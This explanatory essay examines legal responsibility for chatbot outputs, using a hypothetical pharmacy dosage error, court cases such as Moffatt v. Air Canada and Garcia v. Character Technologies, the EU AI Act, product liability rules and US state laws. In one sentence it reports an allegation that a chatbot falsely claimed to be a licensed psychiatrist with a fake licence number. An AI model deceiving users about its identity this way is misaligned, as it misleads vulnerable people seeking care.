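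Making every deployer responsible for the model's faults would waste a lot of work. Suppose the model gets spoon sizes wrong in one dosage answer out of 5,000. A pharmacy would need about 15,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A hundred pharmacies would each have to repeat that search, and none could retrain the model afterwards. The developer could test thousands of unit conversions automatically, because their answers are known, and fix the fault for everyone.

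This is the main argument for giving more duties to the developer, which usually also has more money and technical staff. But the developer can't foresee every leaflet library and customer. If it had to answer for all of them, it might forbid whole fields of use, as Google does with medical advice, or insist on reading far more private conversations. Some useful services would disappear, including ones that their deployers would have tested well.

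Giving each duty to whoever controls the faulty layer avoids asking a firm to repair something it can't change. The pharmacy would correct its leaflets and the developer would deal with the spoons. But many failures come from a combination of layers. Selling two strengths of syrup under one name would have done less harm if the model had asked which bottle the father had, and the model's short answer would have been correct if the chain had sold only one strength. Each firm could honestly blame the other while the father waited for someone to take his complaint seriously.

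For the pharmacy, the best arrangement probably separates the duty to respond from the duty to repair. The chain would answer to the father, stop the harmful advice and test the whole service, because only it can do all three. The firms would then use their logs to decide who should fix each cause. The developer would have to investigate credible reports about its model, tell the chain what it found, and warn other deployers if they might have the same problem.

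## What courts and laws say about who answers for outputs

The father in the pharmacy example may want compensation for his daughter's double dose. The law decides separately who must compensate an injured person, whether the firm that pays can recover the money from the other firm, and who owes duties to a regulator. A court might order the pharmacy chain to pay the whole claim, but the chain might recover only £24,000 from the developer because their contract caps the developer's liability. A regulator might fine the developer for poor documentation even if nobody had been hurt.

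Courts have decided very little about who answers for the outputs of services built on rented models. The main rulings so far are a small-claims decision from Canada and some preliminary decisions from the United States. Many of the relevant statutes are new.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website that day for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline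 refused.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on. It found all five parts of the claim proven:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading. An airline representative had admitted as much in an email.
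3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, since a customer has no way to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, because they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

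The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada's third defence, based on its contract terms, failed because it never produced the relevant ones. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision has limited legal weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on written submissions. In an email to a mailing list of legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, though according to The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), an English court would probably take a similar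 approach.

The decision also doesn't mention a model supplier. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so we can't tell from the ruling whether the chatbot used a language model. The case therefore supports holding a deployer responsible to its customer, but doesn't show that only the deployer is responsible. If another firm had built the chatbot, Air Canada might have had a contract claim against that firm.

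The pharmacy is in a similar position to Air Canada because it chose to offer the chatbot and invited customers to use it. It could argue that the correct dose was on the leaflet in the father's box. This argument is somewhat better than the airline's, and a court might reduce the award if it thought he should have checked the leaflet. But a general warning that answers may be wrong won't necessarily protect the pharmacy. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, argues that such a warning may count for less when a firm invites important questions, answers them without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person.

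### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son tested whether a claim could proceed against anyone besides the firm that ran the chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Character Technologies developed the app's language model and ran the service. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked.

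In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of the attempts by the defendants, including Google, to end the case early. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish what Google did.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

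The judge said Google would not be liable as a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public. She compared this with an earlier case where generic drug makers had copied another company's label, but that did not make the company a supplier of their products. Garcia, however, alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. If true, this could make Google liable.

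It might be harder to hold an ordinary developer liable by the second route, substantial participation. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company that had designed car seats jointly with a carmaker, which did not count as substantial participation. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of firms may be even less involved in each service. It could still be liable by the first route if the model itself were defective, as it might be if it confused teaspoons with tablespoons.

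Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting wrongdoing by Character Technologies. She would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it; carelessness about warning signs would not have been enough. The judge found the allegation of knowledge plausible because Google's staff had reported dangers in LaMDA, the earlier Google model on which Garcia said the app was based. The alleged help was also tailored to Character Technologies, unlike the service a social network provides to anyone who joins.

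The judge read the complaint generously. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done about the dangers after those early reports. Evidence that they had addressed the dangers might have defeated the claim later.

The defendants had two broader objections:

- They argued that the app was a service, so the rules on defective products didn't apply. The judge allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.
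- They argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge said she was not prepared to decide that it was speech at that stage.

In the pharmacy case, design and expression could be hard to separate. The father might call "10 ml" a fault in the search software, while the chain might call it information. He could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, like Moffatt's, which wouldn't depend on whether the chatbot was a product.

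Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia lost only her claim that the defendants intentionally caused emotional distress. Google disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it.

No trial tested those competing accounts. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. The court filing described a "mediated settlement in principle", according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, and the parties did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise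 the deal or reopen the case. The settlement doesn't show that Google accepted responsibility or reveal how much each company paid.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why it matters whether a claim can reach a supplier. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. It planned to sell the business by the end of the year and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and claimants may have to share the remaining money with its other creditors. A family with a claim against the company would have a strong reason to pursue a richer supplier as well.

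### Other US cases

A case against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, was allowed to proceed on a different theory. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that applicants could pursue discrimination claims against Workday as the employers' agent. The applicants alleged that employers had delegated part of the work of rejecting candidates to Workday. This theory suits a supplier whose software helps make a customer's decisions. It would be harder to use against a developer that rents out a general model and leaves the deployer to decide how to use it.

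Some cases involve only one firm. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports on a lawsuit that alleges Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. The allegations still have to be proven. Google both develops and deploys Gemini, so it can't blame an outside developer for the model.

AI companies may face legal action from states as well as from the people they harm. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* says that Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over alleged harm to children. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

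### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and it doesn't give the father a right to compensation. It also defines "deployer" differently, as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A firm that builds a chatbot on a rented model and offers it under its own name is usually the system's "provider" under the Act.

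| Role in the AI Act | Usual example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Document the model, tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material |
| Provider of an AI system | A firm that builds a chatbot, or has one built, and offers it under its own name | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; for high-risk systems, also manage risks, test, keep records, provide for human oversight and monitor the system after launch |
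| Deployer of an AI system | A firm that uses a finished system in its work | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents |

Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including adversarially, for serious large-scale risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

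If the pharmacy chain served customers in Ireland, it would probably be both the provider and the deployer of its chatbot. If it bought a finished chatbot that another company sold under its own brand, the chain would normally be only the deployer. The heavy duties in the table would apply only if the chatbot were high-risk. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. AI that forms part of certain regulated products, including many medical devices, is also high-risk. A chatbot that works out a dose for a particular child is more likely to be a medical device than one that repeats a leaflet.

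A firm that starts as a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

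The original provider then normally loses its duties for that system but must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. The original provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly said that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A provider's ban on particular uses can therefore affect its regulatory duties as well as the contract.

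The bar for becoming a model's provider is much higher. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The pharmacy's leaflets, system prompt and filters fall far below that threshold. The chain could therefore be responsible for the whole chatbot as a system, while the developer kept its separate duties for the model.

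Model providers' duties under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as did the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A harmful service can therefore be on the market before its main duties under the Act begin, although other safety and consumer laws already apply.

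### The revised Product Liability Directive

Compensation in the EU depends on other laws, especially the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). Each country applies the directive through its national law, and it covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, so the father wouldn't have to prove negligence.

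The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some property damage and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss, so a customer in Moffatt's position would need a different kind of claim.

It isn't certain that a wrong dose given by a chatbot would count as a defect in the software. Under the directive, information isn't itself a product. In 2021, applying the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim from a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. The article should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product.

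The pharmacy could use that decision in its defence. The father could reply that the newspaper only carried someone else's advice, whereas the chatbot's software searched for the wrong leaflet and generated the answer. His argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet settled the question.

Both firms could be liable for the same injury. The chain would probably count as the manufacturer of the chatbot, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, the model. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and made the whole product defective. The misfiled leaflets would be grounds for holding only the chain liable, while the confusion over spoons could make the developer liable too. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the chain's design of the chatbot or from instructions the chain had given the developer.

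When two firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If a court awarded the family €100,000 and the developer were bankrupt, the chain would have to pay all of it. The chain could then try to recover a share from the developer under national law, though their contract might limit that share. No contract between the firms could reduce what the family received.

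Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or arose because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, can itself become liable as a manufacturer. A developer that replaces a rented model could therefore be responsible for a fault that the new version introduces.

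Injured people often can't see how a service works, so a court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The request must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the firm doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the firm can try to prove otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

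### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly passed narrower laws, and they bind different firms:

| Law | Whom it binds | Main effect | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Anyone sued over AI they developed, modified or used | Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | 1 January 2026 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Firms that offer companion chatbots to users | Sets safety and disclosure duties and lets injured users sue | 1 January 2026 |
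| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Firms that make companion chatbots available or control access to them | Requires disclosure and safeguards, and lets consumers sue | 1 January 2027 |

AB 316 would block the argument the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. But defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, so the law doesn't make every firm involved with an AI system liable. The pharmacy couldn't blame the chatbot as if it were an independent person, but it could still blame the developer, and the developer could blame the chain's leaflets.

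Washington's law focuses on the firm that provides the chatbot to users. An early version of the bill also covered anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot, but the legislature dropped that word from the version it passed. The law therefore probably does not cover a developer that only rents out a model, unless a court decides that the developer controls access to the chatbot. It clearly covers a developer that offers its own companion chatbot.

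Washington's law requires firms to tell users that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that (Mayer Brown, 2026). Consumers can sue for their actual losses under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Unlike Washington's law (LexBlog), Oregon's similar law, SB 1546, also offers statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that consumers can claim without proving the size of their loss.

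Washington's companion chatbot law probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* says the law covers chatbots that sustain relationships over several interactions and excludes certain business bots. The law more likely covers a talking toy like Kumma, which chats with the same child every day. General consumer law can still apply to the pharmacy. Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026) warns that federal regulators may act against chatbots that mislead users or hide important limits.

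### Test records as evidence

A firm's test records can help it show that it took reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no such records. Its defence might have been stronger if it had shown that it regularly tested its chatbot on questions about fares, corrected the errors and checked the corrections. The Legal 500 says that courts have yet to decide how often a firm should test its chatbot, but that they will probably ask what the firm did to identify, monitor and reduce the risk.

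The pharmacy chain's records would be most useful if they showed which version the team tested, how it chose the questions, who judged the answers, what failed and what the chain did about it. The developer's test results would be a poor substitute. Jones Walker advises firms not to assume that a supplier has assessed the risks of their particular use.

A clean test result can also prove less than the firm hopes. If the chain told a court that its chatbot had passed 300 random tests, the father's expert could reply that the chatbot might still give hundreds of bad answers a day. The tests would still be evidence of care, but the chain would have to explain why it thought 300 were enough for advice about medicine.

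The same records can show that a firm knew about a danger. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative emailed Moffatt that the airline had noted the chatbot's misleading words so that it could update the chatbot. The email came too late to prove that the airline had known about the fault when Moffatt booked. But a customer misled by the chatbot a month later could have used the email to show that Air Canada had already been warned.

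For the pharmacy, the worst document might be an old test report that lists the confusion between spoons as a known problem but shows no sign that anyone acted on it. In many US states, a jury can award extra damages to punish a firm that consciously ignored a serious danger. The chain doesn't have to fix every fault at once, and it might reasonably leave a rare spelling mistake for later if it recorded why. It would have much more trouble defending leaving a possible overdose unfixed when it could have added a dose limit in an afternoon.

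Not looking for faults is a poor strategy in a negligence case, because a court can ask what a careful firm should have known. It also doesn't help much under the Product Liability Directive, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it didn't know about. Ignorance is more useful against a claim like Garcia's for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge, so a developer could worry that reports from deployers will be used against it. But a developer that investigates a warning and fixes the model has a much better answer in court than one that does nothing about it.

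Firms may also fear that a repair will look like an admission of fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents an injured person from using a repair made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect. The court may allow the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible if the firm disputes that. The rule doesn't exclude evidence of what the firm knew before the injury, and it may not cover a report on what went wrong.

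A quick repair can destroy evidence that both sides need. Once the pharmacy separates the two syrups in its library and changes the system prompt, it may not be able to reproduce the answer the father received. The Mondaq commentary notes that a firm may have to preserve records after a wrong answer and find out whether other users were affected. The chain should switch off dosage answers immediately, then save the conversation, the retrieved leaflet, the prompt and the model version before its engineers change anything else.
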